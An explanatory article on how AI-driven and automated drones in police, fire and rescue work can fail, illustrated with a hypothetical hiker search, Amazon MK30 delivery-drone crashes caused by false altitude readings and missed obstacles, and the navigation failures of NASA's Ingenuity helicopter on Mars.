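# Mission-critical failures of AI-driven aircraft in public-safety work, and how to list them in advance

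## Public-safety drones and what counts as a mission-critical failure

Police, fire and rescue services use drones, small aircraft with no pilot on board, to look at emergencies from above. At first people steered the drones and watched the video, but software now does a growing share of both jobs. It flies the route, avoids obstacles and, in some systems, marks people, vehicles or damage in the video. If the software fails, the drone may fall on somebody. The drone may also fly correctly while its software fails to detect an injured walker in a wood, leading the rescue team to rule out that wood. Both are mission-critical failures, meaning failures that can injure someone or prevent the mission from achieving its purpose, even if the aircraft lands intact.

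### First-responder drones in 2026

The most organised form of this work is the "drone as first responder" (DFR) programme. An agency keeps drones in weatherproof docks, often on rooftops, and launches one from a control room when a suitable call comes in. The drone often arrives before any crew. Sheh, Harriss and Geappen note in *Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety* that such a drone no longer flies near a handheld controller. Several models therefore carry SIM cards and connect through 4G and 5G networks. The calls include crimes, fires, car accidents and missing-person reports, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Drone Debrief*.

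Nobody has an exact count of these programmes. *Drone as First Responder*, a brief for police written after April 2025 by the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), puts the number of US agencies that use drones in some way at about 1,700, of which only several dozen had a DFR programme. Permission to fly has spread much faster than the programmes. An agency needs an FAA waiver to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, and in April 2025 the FAA cut the wait for most applicants from months to about a week. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that more than 1,000 public-safety agencies had obtained waivers under the faster process by February 2026, compared with 976 waivers in the seven years before it. Some of those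 agencies have yet to launch anything. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Part 108, a general US rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review in early December 2026.

Some programmes are already large. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports figures that police leaders gave at a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. Cincinnati went from nine docked drones in July 2025 to 25 by March 2026, enough to cover roughly 90% of the city. Jefferson Parish in Louisiana had 26 and had flown them about 17,000 times since November 2025. Fire services came to the idea later. Firehouse's *CSPE Center for Innovation Releases Fourth Strategic Scan* describes a survey of accredited fire departments in May and June 2026, which the organisers kept short because DFR programmes were new. In Tucson, Arizona, police and firefighters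 have begun a joint one-year trial, and Cree's *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls* lists missing-person searches among the calls that qualify.

Sources disagree about how much of this is AI. EFF describes a shift from human-operated surveillance to autonomous, AI-based drones. *Aerial AId Closeout Report* (Slagel, Lehman and colleagues, 2025), the record of a NASA project on emergency drones, calls current US practice "far from autonomous". A pilot flies to the scene, somebody watches the video, and people pass on what they see by voice. The two accounts are compatible if flying the drone is considered separately from watching the video. Flying is more automated, though unevenly, while people still do most of the watching. CJTTEC found that police in Miami Beach still fly most missions by hand while they test a feature that automatically sends a drone to the location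 of an officer's body camera.

### From the emergency call to the crew

A mission begins on the ground, where staff listen to incoming calls, pick those where a view from above would help, and check that temperature, wind, rain and visibility allow a flight. Once in the air, the drone performs a chain of six functions: sense, locate, recognise, decide, act and report.

Sensing collects raw signals from colour and thermal cameras, a satellite receiver and motion sensors. Locating uses those signals to estimate where the drone is, how high it is and what is near it. Both functions usually use conventional software, which engineers write as explicit rules and equations. For instance, a camera-based navigation program tracks patches of ground texture between frames and calculates the drone's movement from how they shift. Some drones add a learned model, for example to estimate distances from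 images.

Recognising means labelling part of the picture, for example as a person, a car, flames or a collapsed wall. The software for this is nearly always a learned model, a neural network that engineers train on thousands of labelled images. They don't write a rule for what a person looks like from above, so they have no rule to check for faults afterwards.

Deciding covers where to fly next and whether to circle back for a second look. Most systems use a combination of written rules, a route planner and a person for this, though researchers have trained neural networks for parts of it, such as collision avoidance. The flight controller, a conventional program, handles acting by adjusting the motors many times a second.

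Reporting takes the result to the people who need it. In Fresno, California, the pilot talks to officers over the radio, and they can also open the video on a car computer or a phone, according to Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit*. Slagel and colleagues foresee a shared map that marks people and hazards as the drone finds them. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, can also write the scene report, which adds a second learned model at the end of the chain.

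Learned models are thus used mainly for recognising and reporting, while conventional code does most of the rest. The crew cannot see this difference. If a detector correctly identifies a casualty but the navigation software has the drone's position wrong, the crew still walks to the wrong place.

### A missing hiker at dusk

In an invented example, a hiker has not come home, and her car is parked beside a wood. A drone takes off from a dock at the nearest fire station to search one square kilometre of mixed woodland at dusk. It flies 60 m above the ground with a colour camera and a thermal camera, and its onboard person detector is a neural network. The drone finds its position using satellites and its cameras. One remote operator supervises the flight over a mobile-phone link, can intervene, and passes any find to a team on foot.

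By a rough estimate, one battery lasts long enough for the drone to search the square once, with little time left for a second look. Suppose the thermal camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view. From 60 m up, it covers a strip about 69 m wide (2 × 60 × tan 30°), so the drone needs 15 parallel strips, or 15 km of flying, to cover the square. At 8 m per second, that takes 31 minutes, not counting turns and the trip from the dock. Skydio's *The Modern DFR Deployment* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the average flight time of a first-responder drone.

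The thermal image is coarse. CJTTEC describes a popular camera unit whose thermal sensor has 640 by 512 pixels. If the 640 pixels span the 69 m strip, each covers about 11 cm of ground, and a person lying flat fills an area of roughly 5 by 16 pixels. Branches will hide part of that area.

### The vocabulary of failure

The terms below have fixed meanings, and each has an example from the hiker search.

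| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss | The drone flies 30 m lower than its software calculates. Over a meadow nothing happens; over tall spruces it hits a treetop. |
| Loss of function | The system gives no output, and its users can tell | The thermal picture on the operator's screen goes black. |
| Misleading output | The system gives a wrong output with no sign that it is wrong | The map shows the drone 80 m east of its true position. |
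| Missed detection (false negative) | Something is present and the detector does not report it | The hiker lies under a branch and no marker appears. |
| False alarm (false positive) | The detector reports something that is not there | A boulder still warm from the sun gets the label "person". |
| Operating conditions | The weather, light, terrain, height and tasks for which engineers designed and tested a system | Daylight, open country, light wind, 30 to 80 m above the ground. |
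| Distribution shift | A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use | The training images show people standing in fields at noon; the hiker is lying in a wood at dusk. |

A drone can enter a hazardous state with every component working. If the detector's makers tested it only in daylight over open country, the drone enters such a state when it crosses the edge of the wood at dusk. This kind of distribution shift is common in the field. Emergency workers and drone companies told Slagel and colleagues that image classifiers perform poorly from the air, because few training images show emergency scenes from that angle.

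### Why a wrong answer is often worse than none

When the thermal picture goes black, the operator notices and can switch to the colour camera, recall the drone, or tell the ground team that nobody has searched the northern half of the search area. A misleading output prompts none of these responses, because everything on the screen looks normal.

This affects how a commander assigns teams. Suppose she puts the chance that the hiker is in this square at 60% and believes that the detector's recall, the share of the people present that it reports, is 90%. The drone covers the whole square and the detector reports nobody. By Bayes' rule, the chance should now fall to (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4), or about 13%, so she sends the ground team elsewhere. But if the true recall under trees at dusk is 40%, the correct figure is (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4), or about 47%, and the team has left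 the most likely place. If the detector had failed outright, her estimate would have stayed at 60% and the square would have stayed at the top of her list. These numbers are invented, but whenever the true recall is lower than the commander believes, an empty result makes her too ready to send teams away from the hiker.

Agencies already act on drone video that shows nothing. Cincinnati called off a field officer in 21% of cases, according to Police1, and Fresno closed about 20% of calls without officers on the ground. In Orlando, if a lone caller reports gunfire and the drone's camera shows nothing, the police may lower the urgency and send fewer officers to check. In these programmes, a person watched the video. If a detector replaces that person, the same decisions will depend on its recall.

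In the HSToday opinion piece *Four Reasons Why Autonomous Drone Demos Can Mislead Public Safety Buyers*, drone-navigation researcher Alessandro Saviolo argues that the failures that matter most tend to be gradual. The position estimate drifts, or the software's interpretation of the video gets worse while the feed stays up, and the operator still feels in control. He gives no failure counts, so this is an expert's judgement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

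There are exceptions. A drone that can no longer estimate its position among trees may crash within seconds, while a position error of two metres may do no harm. A false alarm, such as a boulder marked by mistake, is cleared up once somebody walks over to check, though after a long run of them the operator may start to ignore markers.

### Harm from the aircraft and harm from its information

A drone can hurt people directly, by falling on them or by colliding with a helicopter. Most aviation rules address this danger, and the FAA restricts flights out of the pilot's sight because of it. When the FAA waives that restriction, it does not certify what the drone's software can recognise.

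A drone that lands undamaged can still cause harm if people act on wrong information from it. In KGUN's *Tucson tests drones for public safety*, the city's fire chief, Sharon McDonough, explains that firefighters die when they fall through roofs whose condition nobody below can see, and that a drone's view would let her order everyone off. In KJZZ's *Collaborative drone program allows Phoenix firefighters, police to survey a scene* (2026), a Phoenix fire officer says the video can show that part of a building has collapsed and that the rest is unsafe. If the software labels a weakened roof as sound, the crew stays on it. CJTTEC gives a police example, in which the drone shows whether a person reported to be armed is really holding a phone or a lighter. A mistake there could get an innocent person shot.

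One fault can cause both kinds of harm. If the hiker drone's position estimate drifts, the aircraft may hit a tree, and anyone it finds before then will appear in the wrong place on the map.

### Three questions for judging a failure

Any long list of possible failures needs an order, which can be found by asking three questions. Engineers doing a formal hazard analysis ask versions of these questions about each part and each command.

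Failures differ in severity. If the drone misses a hiker, she may die of cold overnight. A false alarm sends the ground team on a walk of perhaps twenty minutes, which is a minor delay unless the hiker is dying somewhere else.

Some conditions that trigger failures are common even though they sound like special cases, such as darkness. Skydio, a manufacturer with night-capable drones to sell, found that 58% of flights in round-the-clock programmes took place between 8pm and 8am. Even half that share would make poor performance in the dark a routine problem. Thermal cameras help only in part. MTAS (2026), an advisory service for Tennessee's towns, found them on most of the police drones it surveyed, but they do nothing for a detector trained only on daylight images.

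Whether anyone would notice a failure in time depends partly on how long they have, which can range from seconds to hours. If a false height reading makes the drone sink at 3 m per second from 60 m towards 25 m treetops, the operator has about 12 seconds to spot the problem and respond over a phone link. In Fresno, trained pilots may run several drones at once, which leaves less attention for each. If the drone fails to detect a missing hiker, the operator has hours to correct the error, but nothing reveals it during that time. The strip of wood looks empty on the screen, the drone flies on to the next one, and the first sign of the error may come when somebody finds the hiker the following day.

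## False altitude and unseen obstacles: the accidents of Amazon's MK30 drone

A false height reading can leave an operator far less than 12 seconds to react. On 16 December 2024, at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, the software on two drones wrongly registered a landing and switched off their motors in mid-air, four minutes apart. Both were MK30s, the model Amazon's Prime Air service uses for customer deliveries. Since then, MK30s have hit a crane, an apartment building and two overhead cables.

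The MK30 carries parcels, but its flights resemble those of a first-responder drone. It leaves a depot, flies low over houses beyond its operator's sight, descends almost to the ground and climbs away. The trade site DroneXL (2026) gives its maximum take-off weight as 83 pounds (38 kg) and its maximum cargo as five pounds. Six propellers lift it vertically before it tilts to fly on its wings at up to 73 mph (33 m per second). To deliver a parcel, it descends to about 43 m, then goes straight down to just under 4 m and releases the box.

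### A landing registered at 66 metres

*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, gives the fullest account of the Pendleton crashes. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone released its package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut the power to all six propellers, and the fall destroyed it. The second drone also cut power to its propellers, at 183 feet (56 m) above a taxiway. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 seconds, which is too little time for a remote operator to work out what has happened and restart the motors. The drone in the missing-hiker example searches from about the same height.

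The height reading came from a lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses at the ground and times the reflections. A pulse takes about 440 nanoseconds to reach the ground from 66 m and return, but only about three to return from a raindrop half a metre from the sensor. The software therefore needs a threshold for how strong a reflection must be to count as ground. A low threshold helps over dark surfaces, which reflect little light, but it also lets through reflections from raindrops and dust. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) reports that a software change had made the lidar more sensitive. The lidar falsely indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, and the landing software stopped the motors.

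The lidar produced a misleading output, and everything after it worked as designed. The software stopped the propellers, as it should when an aircraft is on the ground. If the lidar had returned no reading, the software would not have registered a landing.

The official finding is narrower than the press accounts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents, filed one of the crashes under the number WPR25LA063. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of that record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. The NTSB also told the New York Post, in a statement quoted by DroneDJ, that the drones had wrongly determined that they had landed.

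Sources disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg describes light rain and says the NTSB found that the update made it easier for rain to confuse the sensors. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. Both could be right, because a weather station even a short distance away can miss a light shower. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later crash at Pendleton, for example, takes its weather from an airport station one nautical mile away, 20 minutes after the accident. Whether or not it rained that day, rain could plausibly confuse the sensors. Amazon wrote on its website in early 2025 that dust near Phoenix sometimes interfered with an altitude sensor and could, in extremely rare cases, produce a wrong height.

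No published investigation has implicated a learned model. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the incident to an "AI malfunction", but the summary is labelled AI-generated. The other sources describe conventional parts: a range sensor, a sensitivity setting and a rule for recognising touchdown. Amazon has declined to explain how its altitude sensing works, so a learned component remains possible.

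### The contact switches that Amazon removed

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, detected the ground with lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that stuck out from its underside and pushed in on touchdown. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27's software confirmed a landing if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes.

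Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that regulators had validated the design.

If Bloomberg describes the voting rule correctly, the critics have the better argument about this fault. In mid-air neither switch touches anything, so the two switches outvote a false lidar reading and the motors keep running. Amazon's objection is stronger as a general point, because switches fail too. If mud or ice jammed both prongs, they would outvote a correct lidar reading and stop the motors in flight.

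Nobody outside Amazon knows why it removed the switches. Bloomberg suggests the reason was cost, weight or a change of task. Amazon designed the MK27 so it could land in customers' backyards, whereas the MK30 drops its parcels from the air. But the MK30 still lands at its depot and, in an emergency, wherever it can.

The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including some to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025, and commercial deliveries resumed in April. Kudrna said the company now used several sensor inputs, so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause an accident. She would not describe how the system works, so outsiders cannot judge how independent those inputs are.

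The "landed" state needs independent confirmation more than most states do, because it allows the software to shut off the motors, and nobody can undo a mistaken shutdown in time. A hazard analysis that takes each command in turn would probably have listed "motors off while airborne". The best confirmation comes from sensors that work on different physical principles. A barometer measures air pressure, which is about 8 hectopascals lower at 66 m than on the ground. Motor current shows whether the propellers are still carrying the aircraft's weight. Even a plausibility check on the lidar alone would help, since an aircraft descending at 3 m per second cannot be at 66 m in one reading and on the ground a tenth of a second later.

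If confirming a landing requires too much agreement between sensors, the software may leave the propellers turning next to people after the aircraft has landed.

### How often two sensors fail together

A second sensor adds little protection if the same thing can disable both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent parts or aircraft.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two height sensors gives a false reading once in 1,000 flights, and that a crash requires both to be false on the same flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of both on one flight is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects both. That cause makes both sensors fail once in 10,000 flights (0.1 × 1/1,000), a hundred times as often as if all their failures were independent.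 Their other failures coincide less than once in a million flights (0.0009 × 0.0009), so they add little to the total.

Amazon flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. At that rate, a failure that happens once in a million deliveries would occur about twice a year, and one that happens once in 10,000 would occur about every 40 hours. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would barely help if the same cause disabled all three.

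The shared cause can be the weather, even when no part connects the two sensors. If it rains on one flight in 100, and each of two lidars fails on one rainy flight in ten but never in dry air, then each lidar fails on one flight in 1,000 overall. Both fail on one rainy flight in 100 (1/10 × 1/10), which is one flight in 10,000 overall. Engineers who multiplied the two average failure rates would get one in a million and underestimate the danger by a factor of 100.

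According to Amazon's post, the company's engineers look for designs in which one power source supplies both a component and its backup, and remove them. Backups are harder to keep independent in software. The two Pendleton aircraft suffered the same fault after the same update, so the second would have been useless as a backup for the first. An operator with several drones can reduce this risk by installing an update on one and flying it in rain and dust before updating the rest.

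### The crane at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025 two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's factual text on the first aircraft, which the independent search site NTSB Reports reproduces, and NTSB Reports' entry on the second give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 2 km from Amazon's depot. |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew does its morning scan of the area and finds no obstruction. |
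| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane. |
| 09:47 | The first MK30 leaves the depot on a route planned at about 61 m above the ground. |
| 09:49 | It hits the crane's boom. The crane operator stops work to assess the strike. |
| 09:56 | The second MK30 leaves the depot, also heading north and then east. |
| 09:58 | It hits the stationary crane. |

Nobody was hurt, though a battery caught fire. The ground crew missed the crane because it was on the site at 06:58 but workers had not yet raised it. Amazon's crews scanned in the morning and again at about midday, so a structure that went up at eight could stand for about four hours before they looked again.

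The aircraft's sensor readings are not public. Poor conditions do not explain what happened, since it was daylight, the air was calm and visibility was ten miles. Amazon had already tested the drone with a crane erected as an obstacle, according to its post from early 2025.

The recorded heights do not establish what happened either. The first aircraft's data stop at about 61 m, close to its planned height, yet the crane operator estimated both impacts at 46 to 50 m. The second aircraft dropped from about 61 m to 18 m in its last four seconds of data. It may have fallen after the impact or begun descending before it, and FLYING did not resolve this in its reading of the preliminary reports.

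Amazon conducted its own review of the accident. WSVN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood* includes the company's statement to CNN that it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology. Amazon still added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. If Amazon is right that nothing malfunctioned, the aircraft could not be relied on to avoid an unmapped crane in cruise and depended on the route plan and the ground crew for protection. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents US pilots, saw signs of a "systemic problem" and cited the accident in its comments on the proposed Part 108 rule. The NTSB's factual reports on the two aircraft give no probable cause.

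The second aircraft took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. By then the crane operator knew about the obstacle, but nothing in the NTSB's text suggests that he had any way to alert Amazon. The first drone could send no more data after it crashed. The text leaves out what Amazon's staff saw on their screens during those seven minutes, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed the loss before the second flight took off. A standing rule that closes a route when an aircraft disappears without explanation, and keeps it closed until somebody finds out why, could have stopped the second flight without anyone at Amazon knowing about the crane.

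### Two cables and a wall

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, hit an overhead internet cable while climbing after a delivery. According to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, the FAA confirmed the strike, the time and the aircraft's registration. Amazon said that the cable was thin, the drone made an automatic emergency landing, nobody was hurt, and the company reported the accident itself and paid for the repair. Video appears to show the drone tangled in the cable before slowly descending. The NTSB decided not to investigate because the accident fell below its threshold, so it will publish no finding on why the drone failed to avoid the cable.

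Amazon calls that manoeuvre a "safe contingent landing". According to FLYING, the drone starts one when it meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or air traffic, or in rare cases when several systems fail. It switches from forward to vertical flight, and its perception system scans the surroundings for a clear place to land. In Waco, the manoeuvre limited the damage after the collision but did not prevent it.

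The manoeuvre had already gone wrong in a test at Pendleton in February 2025. Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. According to the NTSB, the MK30 detected the drone, descended to get away from it, struck the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then made an unplanned ascent, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB blamed the failure to keep clear of the cart and did not explain why the MK30 took off again.

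The crash in Richardson, Texas, on 4 February 2026 is the hardest to interpret. An MK30 hit the side of an apartment building and fell, and DroneXL reports that a bystander smelled smoke and filmed the propellers still spinning. AeroXplorer's *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* suggests a weakness in how the aircraft detects its surroundings, while Amazon said only that it was investigating. That suggestion is based on the pattern of earlier collisions, but an apartment building is neither thin nor newly erected, and a position error, a gust or a failed motor could equally have caused the crash. DroneXL still described the investigation as open in April 2026.

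The most recent collision happened on 20 November 2026 in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. Here too the drone had made its delivery and was climbing away. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, it struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage and became entangled in power lines. The customer, Jim Brennan, watched the drone come up under the wire and lose control, and press accounts say it lost a propeller. Amazon said the drone "landed on a resident's garage". Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026) reports that the power company had to switch off a supply line and that recovering the drone took about three hours.

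The preliminary report gives no cause. By 24 November the NTSB had not decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* later said both agencies were investigating.

Passing Amazon's motor-failure tests does not prove that the drone can survive hitting a cable. In those tests, software stops one of the six motors, and the drone has to stay in the air and return. A cable can also pull the drone sideways and damage more than one propeller, though investigators have not established whether either happened at Huntington Woods.

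Nobody outside Amazon can calculate a reliable accident rate. DroneXL put Prime Air's total at roughly 16,000 deliveries in February 2026. By then, at least four aircraft had hit something on delivery flights, or about one for every 4,000 deliveries. The service has since delivered hundreds of thousands of packages, so the rate has probably fallen a lot. The accident count is less certain. According to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, operators must report only serious injuries and damage above $500 to property other than the drone. Unnamed sources also told the station about an earlier emergency in Michigan, which Amazon has not confirmed.

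### Why wires and new structures escape maps and sensors

A map protects a drone only from obstacles that somebody has recorded. Prime Air's planning software builds a detailed model of each area and routes flights around known buildings, bridges and power lines. A crane put up the same day is too new to be in the model. The cable from a street pole to a house may be missing even if it has hung there for years, because it is too thin to show up in most aerial images and too low for aviation's lists of tall obstacles. Michael Healander, whose company Airspace Link helps coordinate drone traffic, told WXYZ that some low-level locations "aren't mapped well enough". He proposed more detection on the aircraft itself.

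Amazon says the MK30 can navigate around obstacles missing from satellite imagery, such as clotheslines, according to WSVN. A clothesline is about as thin as the cables in the Waco and Huntington Woods collisions, so the claim cannot hold in every case. Amazon does not disclose how much of the drone's perception system is a neural network and how much is conventional software, so the collisions cannot be attributed to either.

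Cables are hard for any camera to detect. If a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, each pixel covers about 1.2 cm at a distance of 20 m, so a cable 1 cm thick is narrower than a single pixel. The cable may still appear as a faint line against a pale sky, but it usually disappears against branches or roof tiles. At its top speed, the MK30 covers those 20 m in 0.6 seconds.

Measuring the distance to a cable is harder still. A pair of cameras measures distance by finding the same point in both images, but a plain horizontal cable looks identical along its whole length, so cameras mounted side by side have no distinct point to match. A scanning lidar measures only where its pulses land. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, the gaps between them at 20 m are about 7 cm wide, and most pulses miss the cable. The few that hit it return a weak reflection. Engineers can set the software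 to accept weaker reflections, which is the change DroneDJ describes at Pendleton, but it will then also accept more reflections from raindrops.

After a delivery, the cable may also be above the aircraft. Amazon's account of its obstacle tests at delivery sites mainly covers obstacles below the aircraft. In the February 2025 test, the MK30 detected a drone above it, but a drone is many times thicker than a cable.

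### A rescue drone in rain and among wires

Rescue drones will fly through rain, spray, dust and smoke more often than parcel drones do, because a delivery company can wait for a shower to pass, but rain puts a missing hiker in more danger. An agency should ask whether the manufacturer has tested the height sensor in all these conditions with the software version now installed. It should also ask what evidence the software needs before it stops the motors. Readings from several sensors are poor evidence if the sensors are all optical, because smoke can blind them all at once.

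At 60 m the hiker drone is above most cables. It could hit one when it descends to look under a tree or drop a blanket, or when it climbs away, as in Waco and Huntington Woods. The safest way up is usually the column of air it just descended through, because that is the only part of its surroundings it has shown to be clear. Wind can push a hovering drone out of that column, so the software has to hold the drone's position closely.

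Emergency scenes also change faster than building sites. A fire crew may raise a ladder or a lighting mast minutes after the drone's first pass, and a storm can leave power lines hanging where no map shows them. Amazon's two scans a day would be too infrequent here, so the crew would have to report each new structure to the remote operator as it goes up.

A rescue service that loses a drone faces a pressure that Amazon did not face at Tolleson. The commander will want a replacement in the air at once, and it will probably come from the same dock, with the same software, map and route. The hiker could die if the replacement stays on the ground, but sending it along the same route risks losing it too. A reasonable compromise is to launch it on a different route, well above the height at which the first drone vanished, with the operator watching the video and ready to take over.

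The automatic landing will also work less well than it did in Waco. A wood has few clear spots, and on a street full of firefighters the next crew may be about to use the clear spot. Even a perfect emergency landing ends the search early, so the system has to record which strips the drone completed. Otherwise the commander may count the rest of the wood as searched.

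## Losing track of position: the last flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity

A record of which strips a drone has searched is only as accurate as the drone's estimates of its own position. Without satellite signals, many drones estimate their movement with a downward-facing camera. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had to do this on every flight, because Mars has no satellite navigation. It flew 72 times between April 2021 and January 2024. The last flight ended with four broken rotor blades, most likely because the navigation software could no longer accurately estimate the helicopter's sideways speed.

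### How a camera measures motion

Ingenuity carried an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. Its software added up the accelerations to estimate velocity and the velocities to estimate position, so measurement errors added up too. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² grows into a velocity error of 0.5 m/s after 10 seconds (0.05 × 10) and a position error of 2.5 m (½ × 0.05 × 10²). The software therefore needed frequent corrections from other sensors.

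*Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, by Grip, Lam and colleagues, describes how the software tracked features on the ground using a camera that took 30 greyscale images a second. In one of these, the base image, the software picked out features, which are corner-like spots, typically the edge of a pebble, where a pixel contrasts strongly with an arc of pixels around it. It divided the image into nine tiles and kept the 28 features with the highest contrast in each. In later images, it looked for the small square of pixels around each feature, shifting the square until the brightness matched best. It then discarded features that had not moved in line with the rest.

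A slow flight near the ground and a fast one higher up can produce the same pixel shifts, so calculating speed from them also requires the height. *Vision-Based Navigation for Mars Helicopters* (Delaune, 2021) says each pixel covers an angle of 3.6 milliradians. From 12 m up, that is about 4.3 cm of ground near the centre of the image, so a shift of one pixel per image means a speed of 1.3 m/s. From 5 m, the same shift means 0.54 m/s. Ingenuity measured its height with a laser rangefinder, and its software assumed that all the features lay on a flat surface of known slope.

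A Kalman filter combined the three sources. It keeps a running estimate of the aircraft's motion and tracks how uncertain each part of that estimate is. It uses the inertial data to predict where each feature should appear in the next image, measures the error in that prediction, and adjusts the estimate to correct part of the error. The adjustment is larger when the estimate is uncertain and the measurement is precise.

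All of this is conventional vision software, without a neural network. Grip and colleagues cite a paper with "machine learning" in its title for the corner detector, but people wrote the rule for what counts as a corner, and the learning only finds a quick order in which to test the pixels.

### Flight 72

Engineers knew before Ingenuity flew that sand could make this method fail. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) describes Martian dunes with so little visual texture that camera-based navigation of rovers sometimes failed completely. NASA planned at most five test flights for Ingenuity, over fairly flat, pebbly ground. After those succeeded, the helicopter scouted ahead of the Perseverance rover, over different terrain. On Flight 70, in December 2023, it crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet flown over, according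 to *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter for NASA.

The trouble developed over three flights. SpaceNews, reporting on a briefing by the project's engineers, says the navigation system was starting to have difficulty on Flight 70, though no more than on some earlier flights. On Flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity hit the ground at about 2.5 m/s sideways, five times its design limit of 0.5 m/s, then bounced and ploughed through the sand without visible damage. Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to help the operators work out where the helicopter was.

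JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the timeline. The helicopter climbed to 12 m, hovered, took pictures and began its descent at 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track, so the helicopter made nearly the whole descent without adequate corrections from the camera. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

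JPL's summary does not trace the velocity error step by step, but the design suggests how it could have grown. With few features to correct the estimate, inertial errors accumulate. The remaining features can add to the error, because the ripples look alike and their sides break the flat-ground assumption. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first chief pilot, blamed "visually bland terrain, possibly in combination with high local slopes". The controller could not compensate because it steered by the estimate. If the estimated sideways speed is zero and the true speed is 2 m/s, the controller makes no correction. Below 1 m the software did not use the camera or the rangefinder, by design, so any velocity error left at that height would have lasted until touchdown.

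In the most likely scenario, the helicopter struck the slope of a sand ripple and tilted abruptly. This bent the fast-turning blades beyond their limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so hard that it tore off the rest of one blade, and a surge in power demand cut off communications. Engineers first assumed the blades had hit the sand. They now favor bending because all four blades broke at a similar weak point, which fits a shared load. They still cannot rule out that fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, broke the blades just before landing.

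The lack of features was close to a loss of function in the camera system, but it became a misleading output one step later, because a Kalman filter keeps producing a velocity even when it has almost nothing to base it on. If 50 estimates in a row failed to arrive, which takes a tenth of a second, Ingenuity's flight computer switched to a cruder estimate and began an emergency landing. A wrong estimate that arrived on time would not trigger that rule. Some check did respond to the vision trouble on Flight 71, but it started a landing, and a gentle landing requires a good velocity estimate.

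Ingenuity had no better fallback. Its battery allowed only short flights, and nobody could take over because signals between Earth and Mars take at least five minutes (*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed*, 2025). A rescue drone on Earth has a remote operator, who can see on the video that the ground is moving past while the display shows a hover.

### Flight 6: clear images with the wrong times

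Ingenuity had already survived a navigation failure with a different cause in May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Grip, explains that the helicopter was near the end of a 150-metre leg, flying at 4 m/s at a height of 10 m, when one navigation image was lost. Every later image had an inaccurate timestamp.

Grip does not give the size of the timing error. Suppose it was one image interval, a thirtieth of a second. At 4 m/s the helicopter covers 13 cm in that time, so each feature would appear nearly four pixels from its predicted place. The filter would treat this as an error in its motion estimate and adjust an estimate that had been right. On the real flight, repeated corrections like this made the helicopter swing back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

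The step that discards stray features would probably not have helped, because it removes features that don't match the majority, and a wrong timestamp shifts all the features together.

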